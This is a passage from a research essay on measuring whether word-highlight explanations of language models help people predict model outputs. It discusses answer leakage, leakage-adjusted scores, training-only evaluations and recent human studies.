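| The question is easy | The whole input | Almost everyone is right, and random highlights come close |
| Anyone could find the right words | Words that other people chose | Human-made highlights do as well as the method's |

### Candidates that give the answer away

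Tuan and colleagues drew one distractor from the same conversation as the human reply, which may have given people a clue to the answer. Someone who sees only the four candidates can look for two that share a topic and guess between them, with a 50% chance of being right. In the roses question, only "They are only $20 a dozen" and "Perhaps you'd be interested in red roses" could be about flowers. People scored 36% with random highlights, which is what they would score if they spotted the matching pair in 45% of questions and guessed blindly in the rest, so the random words may not have helped them at all.

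Language models can often find the answer from the choices alone. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) tested this on three multiple-choice datasets, and in 11 of 12 cases the models did better than always choosing the most common answer. The highest accuracy was 58.5%, on HellaSwag, the only one of the three datasets with right answers written by people and wrong answers written by a model. This suggests that the difference in authorship helped. A language model is therefore a cheap way to look for bad candidates before recruiting anyone, although people may miss clues that a model picks up.

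Researchers could also learn how people chose by asking those in an options-only condition to guess the missing message. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, does something similar with a language model. The model answers from the choices alone and then guesses the missing question, and a second prompt checks whether the guess matches the original. If people often guess something like "How much are the roses?", the candidates reveal the message. If they choose correctly but can't guess the message, the right reply probably stands out by its style or length.

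Deleting every question that most people answer correctly from the candidates alone would throw out many good questions, because some correct answers are luck. With four equally plausible candidates and three people per question, at least two people will guess correctly on about 16% of questions. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), on legal multiple-choice tests, argues that removing a clue from every question leaves the measurement intact, but removing the questions that contain it does not. Rewriting the candidates is more work than deleting questions, but it keeps the same messages in the study.

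A better solution is to use the same candidate replies for several messages. *Possible Stories* (2022) describes a reading test in which several questions share one set of answers. A language model trained on the answers alone did worse on it than on three other reading tests. In the hotel example, researchers could write four messages, each asking for either a lift or a meal, at either midnight or noon, so that each of the four replies is right for exactly one message. Someone who sees only the replies would score 25% on average, however strongly they prefer one of them. Each participant should see only one of the four messages, because otherwise they could work out later answers by elimination.

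### Words that help no matter who chose them

The table compares people's scores with random highlights to the scores they would get by guessing.

| Study | Random highlights | Guessing (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuan and colleagues | 20% of a message | 25 | 36 |
| Lu and colleagues | 5 words of a news item | 25 | 46 |
| Lu and colleagues | 5 words of a film review | 50 | 25 |
| *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* | 10% of a film review | 50 | 63 |
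| Jain and colleagues | 30% of a film review, scattered | 50 | 65 |
| Jain and colleagues | 30% of a film review, one passage | 50 | 84 |

Scores for random highlights range from 25 points below guessing to 34 points above it. The only score below guessing counts "I don't know" as wrong. A method that scores 80% on film reviews could therefore be much better than random highlights or slightly worse, and you can't tell which from the guessing rate.

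Even random highlights may be too easy to beat, because many of them are words such as "of" and "the", and a method could do better just by avoiding those. A stricter control would show the rarest words in each message, according to a general list of word frequencies. For "What would the roses cost me?", these would probably be "roses" and "cost", the same words as in the sample question. This control doesn't use the model, so a method that can't beat it hasn't shown that its scores reflect anything specific to the model.

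Comparison with human-made highlights is an even harder test. If people who have never seen the model choose words that work just as well, a high score may only mean that the important words were obvious. People seem to agree on what prompts a reply. In *CausalScore* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024), annotators marked the parts of a conversation that had caused the next reply in 2,444 cases, and they agreed closely on which turns mattered, with a kappa of 0.80. In one example, they linked "how much is the rent?" to "It's $200 a month".

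These marks can't serve as highlights without changes, because they cover an average of 72% to 86% of the turns they appear in, depending on the dataset. For a fair comparison, people would have to choose the same number of words as the attribution method. LERG uses the human reply to choose its highlights, so the people choosing words should see that reply too. A second group could choose words without seeing it, and the difference between the two groups' scores would measure how much seeing the reply helps.

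### An adjusted score

Researchers can combine three of the scores into one number:

adjusted score = (highlights − random) / (full input − random)

This is the method's improvement over random highlights, as a share of the improvement people get from seeing the whole input. It is 0% if the method does no better than random highlights and 100% if people do as well as they would with the whole input. Candidate responses that give the answer away raise all three scores, so subtracting the random score removes some of their effect. But they also narrow the gap between the random and whole-input scores, and subtraction can't correct that, which is one reason to run the options-only condition as well.

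The 2021 dialogue study didn't test people with the whole message, so its adjusted score depends on an assumption about how well they would have done with it. People scored 56.03% with LERG_S highlights and 36.15% with random highlights.

| Assumed full-input score | Calculation | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 19.88 / 38.85 | 51% |
| 90% | 19.88 / 53.85 | 37% |

Both full-input scores are assumptions, although people in other studies scored between 53% and 98% with full conversations. If the true score for these messages is between 75% and 90%, LERG_S provided between a third and about half of the possible improvement. A lower score would make its share larger.

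The adjustment is most useful for comparing studies. Within a study, it doesn't change the ranking of methods. LERG_S would be 14% ahead of Shapley-w at either assumed level, because both have the same denominator.

The adjusted score is also unreliable when random highlights already work well. Suppose people score 84% with random highlights, 86% with the real ones and 88% with the full input. The real highlights close half the gap between random highlights and the full input, so the adjusted score is 50%, but one more point for the real highlights would raise it to 75%. Researchers should therefore publish the three original scores too.

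A score can exceed 100% if people do better with the highlights than with the whole input. This may happen because they have less to read, but it can also mean that the highlights contain information about the answer that the input doesn't.

### Highlights chosen with the answer known

Suppose someone writes, "I've lost my passport and my flight leaves at six." Two of the candidate replies are "Have you called the embassy?" and "You'd better hurry to the gate." Both make sense, so people who see the whole message might choose each one half the time.

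The human reply was the one about the embassy. An attribution method that selects the words that support this reply will probably highlight "lost" and "passport", and perhaps 90% of people will then choose the embassy. The highlights contain only words from the message, but the choice of words reveals which reply was being explained. People therefore find the answer without learning how the model works, which is called leakage. If random highlights score 40%, the adjusted score is (90 − 40) / (50 − 40), or 500%.

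Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, show that this can happen with any method whose scores depend on the answer it is explaining. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all work this way. For such methods, they prove that the following is possible:

average of log P(answer | highlights) > average of log P(answer | whole input)

The highlighted parts can make an answer look more likely than it is, because words that count against the answer get low scores and are left out. In the paper's medical example, a discharge note contains the phrase "denies chest pain". The patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but leaving out "denies" could make it look like 80%.

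LERG's highlights depend on the human reply, so they could have the same problem. This may partly explain why the model in the 2021 study predicted human replies better from LERG_S's top 80% of the message than from the whole message.

Explaining the model's own output would partly solve this. The model computes its output from the input alone, so highlights for that output can't contain outside information about the true answer. Jethani and colleagues prove that such highlights can't beat the whole input on average, at least for a reader who uses the evidence perfectly. But the highlights can still make the model's output look too certain in individual cases. If a model estimates a patient's risk of dying at 52%, highlights for "will die" can leave out everything that points towards survival.

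Jethani and colleagues prefer methods that try to preserve the probabilities of all possible answers. These look for highlights that keep this figure low:

KL = Σ over answers of P(answer | whole input) × log [ P(answer | whole input) / P(answer | highlights) ]

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is 0 when the highlights leave every probability unchanged. In the passport example, the whole message gives the two replies 50% each. If showing only "lost" and "passport" changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, KL is 0.51. Showing only "passport" and "flight" might keep them at 50% each, for a KL of 0. People would then get only half the questions right, but that score would accurately reflect a message that supports both replies. A study that rewards the highest score would therefore favour the more misleading highlights.

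Highlights can also leak the answer through their position. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) formally defines a method as free of label leakage if knowing which parts it selected doesn't change the probability of any label. A method would violate this if it always highlighted the first word of positive reviews and the second word of negative ones. Anyone who knew the pattern would get every answer right, even if the highlighted words were just "the" and "film".

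### A code that machines could read and people couldn't

An experiment by Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, shows how such a code can develop. They describe explanation as communication between three participants. A classifier C assigns a label to an input x. An explainer E sees the input and the label and passes on a few words. A "layperson" L sees only those words and tries to name the classifier's label. Their measure is

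success rate = (1/N) Σ over n of [ C(x_n) = L(E(x_n, C(x_n))) ]

The bracket is 1 if the layperson's label matches the classifier's and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of inputs. A label-guessing study that scores guesses against the model's output measures exactly this quantity.

Treviso and Martins used both people and simple programs as laypeople. The programs had to be simple because a powerful one might do well even with bad explanations. For the human test, two annotators judged 200 film reviews, and two others judged 200 pairs of sentences. The annotators saw the words in shuffled order and could tick a box if they were unsure.

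For each sentence pair, the annotators had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence is "A man sits at a table in a room" and the second is "A woman sits". The annotators saw the second sentence in full, but only selected words from the first.

Treviso and Martins tested existing explainers and some of their own. They trained one of their own together with a machine layperson, rewarding both when the layperson recovered the classifier's label. The training also encouraged the explainer to match the classifier's internal calculations. To discourage secret codes between the two, they banned common words such as "the" and, by the end of training, showed the explainer the classifier's label only 20% of the time.

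| Words chosen by | Reviews: people (%) | Reviews: machine (%) | Pairs: people (%) | Pairs: machine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 73.50 | 84.50 | 65.75 | 72.50 |
| Attention | 89.25 | 93.00 | 72.00 | 76.50 |
| Erasure (repeatedly removing the word with most attention) | 89.25 | 94.00 | 72.50 | 73.50 |
| Jointly trained explainer | 96.75 | 98.50 | 58.00 | 93.50 |
| Human annotators | – | – | 83.25 | 83.50 |

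On film reviews, the jointly trained explainer did best with both the machine layperson and the human ones, using an average of only 2.7 words. For one positive review, it chose "great" and "excellent". On sentence pairs, it again did best with the machine, at 93.5%, but worst with people, at 58%. The annotators were unsure about 65% of its explanations. Most likely, the explainer and the machine had developed signals that made no sense to anyone else.

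The explainer's access to the classifier's label during training made a large difference to this result. In a separate test with machine laypeople, the success rate on sentence pairs was 80.74% when the explainer never had access to the label and 97.49% when it always did. On film reviews, the rate rose from 93.04% to 99.92%, but the explainer used a much narrower range of words, whose entropy (a measure of variety) fell from 6.16 to 3.72. If the unit is bits, that is equivalent to a drop from about 70 equally common words to 13.

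People's success on film reviews is harder to interpret. They matched the classifier 96.75% of the time but the true label only 89.25% of the time. With just two labels, they must have repeated the classifier's mistakes in at least 7.5% of their answers, or 30 out of 400. The classifier was wrong on about 8% of all the test reviews, so if this sample was typical, people repeated almost all of its mistakes. This would happen if the highlights accurately showed why the classifier went wrong, but also if the explainer picked a few positive words whenever the classifier's label was "positive", whether or not the classifier had relied on them.

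For the sentence pairs, a machine given only the second sentence, with no highlights, also matched the classifier about 74% of the time. It reached 75.8% with four random words and 78.7% with the four that had the most attention. The human test had no condition without highlights and none with random words, so the highlights may have contributed very little to people's 72% with attention. People can also guess a lot from the second sentence. For example, the first sentence is unlikely to confirm every detail of "A mean dog is wearing a muzzle to keep it from attacking cats".

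The score for human-made highlights isn't directly comparable with the others. The annotators marked no words in the first sentence when neither relationship applied, so Treviso and Martins left those pairs out. That removed one of the three labels and probably made the task easier. The annotators were also explaining the true label rather than the classifier's prediction.

### Averaging over leaking and non-leaking explanations

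Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, propose a correction for explanations written as sentences, which very easily leak the model's answer. In one example, the question is what marathon runners might be prone to if they push themselves too hard, and the model's explanation is "you are likely to be exhausted". Anyone can match this to the answer "exhaustion" without reading the question.

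Hase and colleagues ask an observer to predict the model's output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as leaking. They then calculate

LAS_1 = average of [ correct(input and explanation) − correct(input) ] over leaking cases

LAS_0 = average of [ correct(input and explanation) − correct(input) ] over non-leaking cases

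LAS = (LAS_0 + LAS_1) / 2

Here "correct" is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability.

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak. In those cases, adding the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 60% to 95%, so LAS_1 is 35 points. In the other 20, it lowers accuracy from 50% to 40%, so LAS_0 is −10 points. LAS gives the two groups equal weight so that the leaking cases don't dominate, which makes it 12.5 points. An ordinary average over all 100 cases would be 26 points.

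The adjustment matters because most explanations leak, including good ones. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time on a set of common-sense questions and 97% of the time on sentence pairs. One model's explanations let an observer predict its output on sentence pairs 99.97% of the time, but their LAS was only 4.34 points, with a margin of error of 4.12.

Hase and colleagues mainly used a language model as the observer. Three of the researchers took its place for 600 examples and agreed with it about leakage 78% of the time. When they asked crowdworkers to rate the explanations, the ratings were more closely linked to leakage than to whether the observer succeeded with both the input and the explanation. So asking people to rate explanations wouldn't avoid the problem.

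This correction doesn't transfer well to highlights. Hase and colleagues test for leakage by checking whether someone can name the output from the explanation alone. A response-picking study counts the same thing as success when the answer key is the model's output, so every right answer would be a case of leakage. Highlights also add no new words to the input, as an added sentence would. Comparing the full input with and without highlights would only measure whether colouring the words helps people predict the model, and people can ignore the colours.

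Highlights have the advantage that they can't state an answer that isn't in the input, but many inputs do contain the answer. If someone asks, "Should I take the bus or the train if it snows?", and the model replies "Take the train", a method may correctly find that "train" in the question made "train" in the reply more likely. Highlighting that word shows people which reply to pick, but not why the model gave that reply. The word "snows" might explain why, but seeing it alone would help people less in picking the reply.

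### Taking the explanations away before the test

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) object to both of these measures in *Evaluating Explanations*. An explainer could highlight a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. A trained machine layperson would soon learn this code and succeed every time. Banning common words or limiting access to the label makes such codes harder to develop but doesn't rule them out.

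They also doubt that averaging solves the problem. If every explanation leaks, LAS is undefined because there are no non-leaking cases. If 999 out of 1,000 leak, the one remaining case determines half of the score. If that explanation happens to turn a wrong prediction into a right one, LAS_0 is 100 points, and LAS is at least 50 as long as the leaking explanations don't lower accuracy overall.

Their alternative is to show explanations only during training. A student learns to imitate a model from examples of its inputs and outputs, with or without highlights. It then predicts the model's output on new inputs, with no highlights in either case. The value of the highlights is

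benefit = accuracy after training with highlights − accuracy after training without them

Pruthi and colleagues tested a deliberately useless method that highlighted the first tenth of the words in positive reviews and the next tenth in negative ones. This method would get a perfect success rate in Treviso and Martins' test. But their machine student was tested without highlights, so it couldn't use their position to tell positive reviews from negative ones. In one experiment with 1,000 training examples, the method lowered the student's accuracy from 91.5% to 82.8%, while attention highlights raised it to 93.9%.

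The same approach has been less successful with people. Thirty crowdworkers each saw 60 film reviews, with highlights on the first 40, and had to predict the model's output on the last 20. The model had misclassified half of the reviews, so someone who always answered with the true sentiment would have scored about 50%. People scored 68% after training with LIME highlights, 69% with attention and 75% with random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant. With ten people per group, the experiment could have missed a real benefit, but it gives no sign that people learned anything useful from the highlights.

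For response picking, the equivalent would be to show people a series of messages, highlights and model replies, then give them new messages in full and ask which reply the model gave. If the highlights showed that a florist's chatbot tends to base its replies on the name of the flower and not on questions about price, people might predict that it will answer "How much are the tulips?" by listing colours. This test would remove leakage, but it would instead measure whether people can learn the model's general habits from highlights. A model may not have habits simple enough to learn from 40 examples, so highlights could describe each reply accurately and still not improve people's predictions.

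### Swapping the reply

Secret codes are less of a danger in an ordinary response-picking study than in these machine experiments, because people can't learn that a comma means "negative" without practice or feedback. But they can follow one-sided highlights such as "lost" and "passport" without training, so researchers most need to check for this kind of leakage.

One way to do this is to calculate the highlights twice for each message, once for the right reply and once for a distractor. A different group of people sees each version, with the same candidate replies. In the passport example, the highlights for the distractor might be "flight" and "six", which would lead most people to choose the gate. If people follow the highlights to the distractor about as often as to the right reply, the score mainly reflects which reply the researchers gave to the method. If people rarely choose the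 distractor from its highlights, the message itself must favour the right reply.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used a similar design, in which they showed people words for and against a predicted label, but they showed both sets together and named the label. A swap test would show the sets separately and ask people to work out which reply each one supports. It would need only one extra group, and the candidate set already contains the distractors.

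## Does a correct choice show what the model relied on?

A correct choice shows that the highlighted words were enough for a person to find the answer, but not that the model found it the same way. How much the choice reveals about the model depends on which answer counts as correct and on whether people have to predict anything beyond the one output the highlights explain.

### What each answer key measures

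| Answer key | What a correct choice shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The human reply | The highlights helped one person work out what another person said | Whether the model would have said anything similar |
| The model's output | The highlights led someone to what the model did, even where it was wrong | Whether the model relied on the same words |
| The true label | The highlights contain good evidence for the truth | Whether the model used that evidence, or even gave that label |

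Tuan and colleagues used the human reply. Because LERG scores words by the model's probabilities, a correct choice in their study shows that words which made the reply more likely for the model also pointed a person towards it. This is fairly weak evidence of what the model relied on, because a word can get the highest score by raising the reply's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, even though the model would almost never give that reply.

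The true label is a poor answer key for testing what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using it to test faithfulness, because an explanation should work for wrong predictions too, and true labels bring people's ideas of what the model should do into the test. These problems make the scores for misclassified texts in Lu and colleagues' study hard to interpret.

The model's output is the best of the three keys, but it can still reward the wrong explanation.

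### A false explanation can beat a true one

Suppose a bank trained its chatbot on old conversations in which almost every message containing "Hello" was about a stolen card. The chatbot now answers any message containing "Hello" with "We have blocked your card." A customer writes, "Hello, somebody took my card on the train." The reply is sensible, but the chatbot gave it because of the word "Hello", not because the customer reported a theft.

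One attribution method correctly highlights "Hello". Another highlights "took" and "card", which had no effect on the chatbot. Each person sees only the words that one of the methods highlighted and picks one of four responses: "We have blocked your card", "We have approved your loan", "We open at nine on Saturdays" or "Your cheque book is in the post".

People who see only "Hello" have to guess, so about 25% of them will be right. Nearly everyone who sees "took" and "card" will be right. Changing the answer key wouldn't help, because a human would have given much the same reply as the chatbot.

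Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar problem with tests of whether explanations help people do a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and so make better decisions, even though the highlights never show what the model relied on. They think a convincing but false explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences, such as when a judge reads a prediction of whether someone will reoffend and believes the reasons given for it.

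### The case for testing people anyway

Tuan and colleagues wanted their human study to show whether people can understand an explanation well enough to respond. Human success is the right measure of that, since an accurate explanation is little use to someone who can't understand it. Faithfulness can be tested separately, as it was in the 2021 study. In the bank example, a necessity test would show that the explanation is false, because removing "Hello" would change the chatbot's reply and removing "took" and "card" would not.

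This division of labour is sensible, but averages from two separate tests can hide how often highlights pass one test and fail the other. Suppose people find the right reply in 56% of questions, and the highlights pass a necessity test in 60%. Both could be true of anywhere from 16% to 56% of questions. Researchers should therefore run both tests on the same highlights and report how often they pass both.

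Asking people to judge faithfulness directly is not a good substitute because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could tell whether an explanation was accurate would already understand the model. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), practitioners rated highlights for both faithfulness and usefulness, and the two ratings did not differ significantly within any example. You would expect this if people had no separate way to judge faithfulness.

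### Guessing which word GPT-2 chose

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022), people saw the whole input, which was the beginning of a sentence, and said which of two words GPT-2 was more likely to have predicted next.

The highlights in this study explain why the model preferred one word to another. After "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary methods often give the highest score to "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". But "crying" would also fit after "from", so this doesn't explain the choice of "barking". Yin and Neubig's contrastive version of leave-one-out, which they call erasure, is

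score of word i = [q(target | x) − q(target | x without i)] − [q(alternative | x) − q(alternative | x without i)]

Here q is the model's output score for a word, x is the input, the target is the word the model predicted, and the alternative is the word it is compared with. Suppose that removing "from" lowers the scores of both "barking" (the target) and "crying" (the alternative) by 5, while removing "dog" lowers "barking" by 3 and leaves "crying" unchanged. Ordinary erasure gives "from" 5 and "dog" 3, so it ranks "from" higher. The contrastive version subtracts the drop for "crying" from the drop for "barking", which gives "from" 0 and "dog" 3.

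Yin and Neubig chose 20 pairs of easily confused words. Ten, such as "himself" and "herself", came from a collection of grammar tests, and the other ten were pairs that GPT-2 often mixed up in Wikipedia text. Ten graduate students in machine learning each judged 40 sentences for each of ten pairs, giving 4,000 answers. GPT-2 was right in half of the sentences, so anyone who always picked the true next word would have scored 50%.

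| Explanation | Accuracy (%) | When GPT-2 was right (%) | When GPT-2 was wrong (%) | Rated useful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38 | 74.50 | 48.25 | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.00 | 78.25 | 49.75 | 62.12 |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.62 | 79.00 | 52.25 | 63.88 |
| Erasure | 63.12 | 79.00 | 47.25 | 46.50 |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.62 | 77.00 | 52.25 | 64.88 |

The first row is the most useful because it shows how well people did without any explanation. Explanations added only 1.7 to 4.2 points. Reporting only the 65.62% would have made the highlights look much more informative than they were.

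When GPT-2 was wrong, people did about as well as a coin toss in every condition. The best explanations raised accuracy in these cases by 4 points, or 16 more right answers out of 400. Yin and Neubig report that contrastive explanations were significantly better than ordinary ones overall, but the differences were only about 1.5 points.

The students' accuracy was somewhat related to their opinions of the explanations. With contrastive erasure, they were right 70.52% of the time when they called the explanation useful and 53.74% when they didn't. But they may have found explanations more useful on easy sentences.

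The students also saw highlights for the prediction they were trying to guess, so some of the gain could come from the highlights giving away the answer. Yin and Neubig argue that highlights don't easily do this, but they calculated theirs from the answer and used different colours for words that raised its score and words that lowered it.

High scores are almost impossible to interpret without a baseline. *INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that people correctly guessed a model's label 91% of the time using word importance. The study had only six participants, four of whom co-wrote the paper, and no condition without explanations. One of the paper's sample explanations also names the label, listing the words that matter most "for the hate speech label".

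### Accuracy before and after explanations

Hase and Bansal avoided leakage by explaining some inputs and testing people on others. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 predictions about two classifiers. One classified short film-review excerpts, and the other used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

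In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. Next, they reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations added and again predicted the model's output on the new inputs. The new inputs never had explanations.

In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, its true label, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input. They predicted what the model would do with the altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

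The model was right on half of the inputs in the forward test. In the counterfactual test, each altered input had a 50% chance of getting the same prediction as the original. Students also had to answer every question, so a method couldn't score well by helping with only a few easy cases.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns of figures group the answers by type of data, and the last two group the same answers by type of test.

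| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor (a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction) | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype (a similar example, with important features) | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary (edits that change the prediction) | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
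| All four combined | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |
| Average accuracy before explanations (%) | 62.7 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 63.1 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME on census records and Prototype on altered inputs. No method clearly helped people predict the film-review classifier's output. But the intervals are wide enough to include gains of 10 points, so these results aren't evidence that the explanations were useless.

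Students saw the same material a second time, which could have helped even without explanations, yet Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone. A group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much the repetition helped.

One of their examples shows how highlights can fail on altered text. The model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive and "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events" negative. The five words LIME selected from the original included all three that were changed, but their weights were below 0.04, compared with a starting value of 0.91, so nothing suggested that changing them would matter. After people saw explanations from the various methods, only 7 of 13 responses were right.

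The students' ratings of the explanations did not match how much the explanations helped them. Besides the film-review result, Hase and Bansal looked at 515 responses about census records. In those responses, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. Students gave the combined explanations one of the two highest ratings on both kinds of data, but those explanations raised accuracy on census records by only 0.3 points. Prototype had the lowest rating on census records and the largest gain on altered inputs. LIME was an exception because it had both the highest rating and the largest gain on census records.

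### Why new inputs make a stronger test

People can pick the correct response just because the highlights for a single output hint at that output. To predict what the model will do with a different input, they need to learn something that remains true when the input changes.

In the bank example, suppose the next customer writes, "Hello, what time do you open on Saturday?" The chatbot answers, "We have blocked your card." People who learned that "Hello" produced the first reply might predict this. People who saw "took" and "card" would wrongly expect the opening hours, so the true explanation now does better than the false one.

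*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports a real case of this with written explanations. GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader could work out GPT-4's answer from that explanation. The reader would also expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but it said the opposite.

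Chen, Zhong and colleagues measured how often such expectations were right:

precision = (1/N) Σ over x′ of [ person's prediction for x′ = model's output for x′ ]

The bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of new inputs x′ for which the explanation implies an answer. On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.02 or less). Two people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38, so noise in the ratings can't explain the near-zero correlation.

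The researchers also checked whether their test could detect bad explanations. When they made the model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. A response-picking study could run the same check with false highlights. In the bank example, the false highlights would raise the score instead of lowering it, which would show that the test wasn't measuring faithfulness.

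Another useful check is to test whether one model's explanation also helps people predict a different model's answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used GPT-5-mini in place of human participants. GPT-5-mini predicted how three smaller models would answer a second question about a passage, with or without an explanation of their first answer. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points. But Llama-3's reasoning raised that share by 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini was predicting Llama-3 and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other two models. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from information about the task that wasn't specific to Llama-3.

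Researchers could show people highlights calculated for another model. If people pick the right reply as often as with the original highlights, the highlights probably reflect the message more than the model. This test works best on messages that the two models answer differently, because models that give the same answer may also rely on the same words.

Highlights have a disadvantage on new inputs because they don't state a rule. Seeing "Hello" highlighted in one message doesn't tell people what would happen in another, and many wouldn't believe it mattered. In the same experiment by Hong and Roth, naming the top-ranked word changed the share of exact predictions by −1.1 to +0.6 points, while quoting the top-ranked sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points. A low score on new inputs can therefore mean that the highlights were accurate but too narrow to generalise from.

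Response picking can still work with new inputs. For long outputs, Chen, Zhong and colleagues suggest mixing the model's output with fake ones and asking people which is real. The fakes have to be outputs that an accurate explanation would rule out.

### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent study found that explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, before and after reading its explanation of the original answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

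The results depended on how the researchers had altered the questions:

| Change to the question | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding background facts | 76 | 82 |
| Replacing a key term with a related one | 76 | 80 |
| Changing a word such as "all" to "some" | 82 | 84 |
| Reversing an assumption | 36 | 40 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
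| Rewritten by Llama-3.3 | 58 | 58 |

Each row covers only 100 questions, so most of these changes could be due to chance. The differences between rows are much larger. A researcher who tested only reversed assumptions would conclude that people can't predict GPT-4, while one who only changed "all" to "some" would conclude that people hardly need an explanation to predict it.

Some explanations also misled people. After reading one that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, a participant changed a correct prediction to a wrong one, assuming that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic, a description that would also fit highlighting "took" and "card".

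These were written explanations, and recent human studies of highlights have mostly relied on ratings. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets people choose which parts of an input to score together. In 64% of comparisons, participants rated the explanations that other people had made with the tool as the most helpful. This supports the tool's design but doesn't show that the explanations helped anyone predict the model better.

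*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's behaviour helped people tell apart samples from different conditions, such as early and late in training. The test collected 277 responses from 32 participants. One description made people do worse, and several of the pairs used to test it contained no example of the behaviour. Highlights could fail in the same way if a new message doesn't contain the words that mattered in the old one.

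Explanations may also help more with some tasks than others. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a 2025 study of generated text in which explanations helped people or models more in predicting outputs for tasks that need a skill than for tasks that need knowledge.

### Do these scores predict better decisions?

Even if people can predict a model well, they may not make better decisions with it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared predicting an AI's output with making decisions with its help. They showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

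In one experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people made the decision themselves. Some had no AI, some saw its recommendation, and some saw its recommendation with an explanation.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
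| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |

In the prediction task, people's accuracy did not differ between the explanations. When people made their own decisions, seeing similar meals helped them notice the AI's mistakes much more than seeing ingredient lists did, but most people preferred the lists. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

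Prediction tasks may force people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it and accept the recommendation. Picking a response requires even more attention to the explanation, because people see only the highlighted parts of the input. Someone who can work out a reply from "roses cost" in an experiment might not look at the highlights when answering customers.

This is only one comparison, and it used photographs, a simulated AI and two kinds of explanation that aren't highlights. It shows that explanations can tie on a prediction task and still differ in usefulness, but not that such tasks never predict usefulness. The nearest evidence on highlights comes from Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni. Their participants could often guess a label from the words LIME selected, but those words didn't clearly help them notice when the model was wrong.

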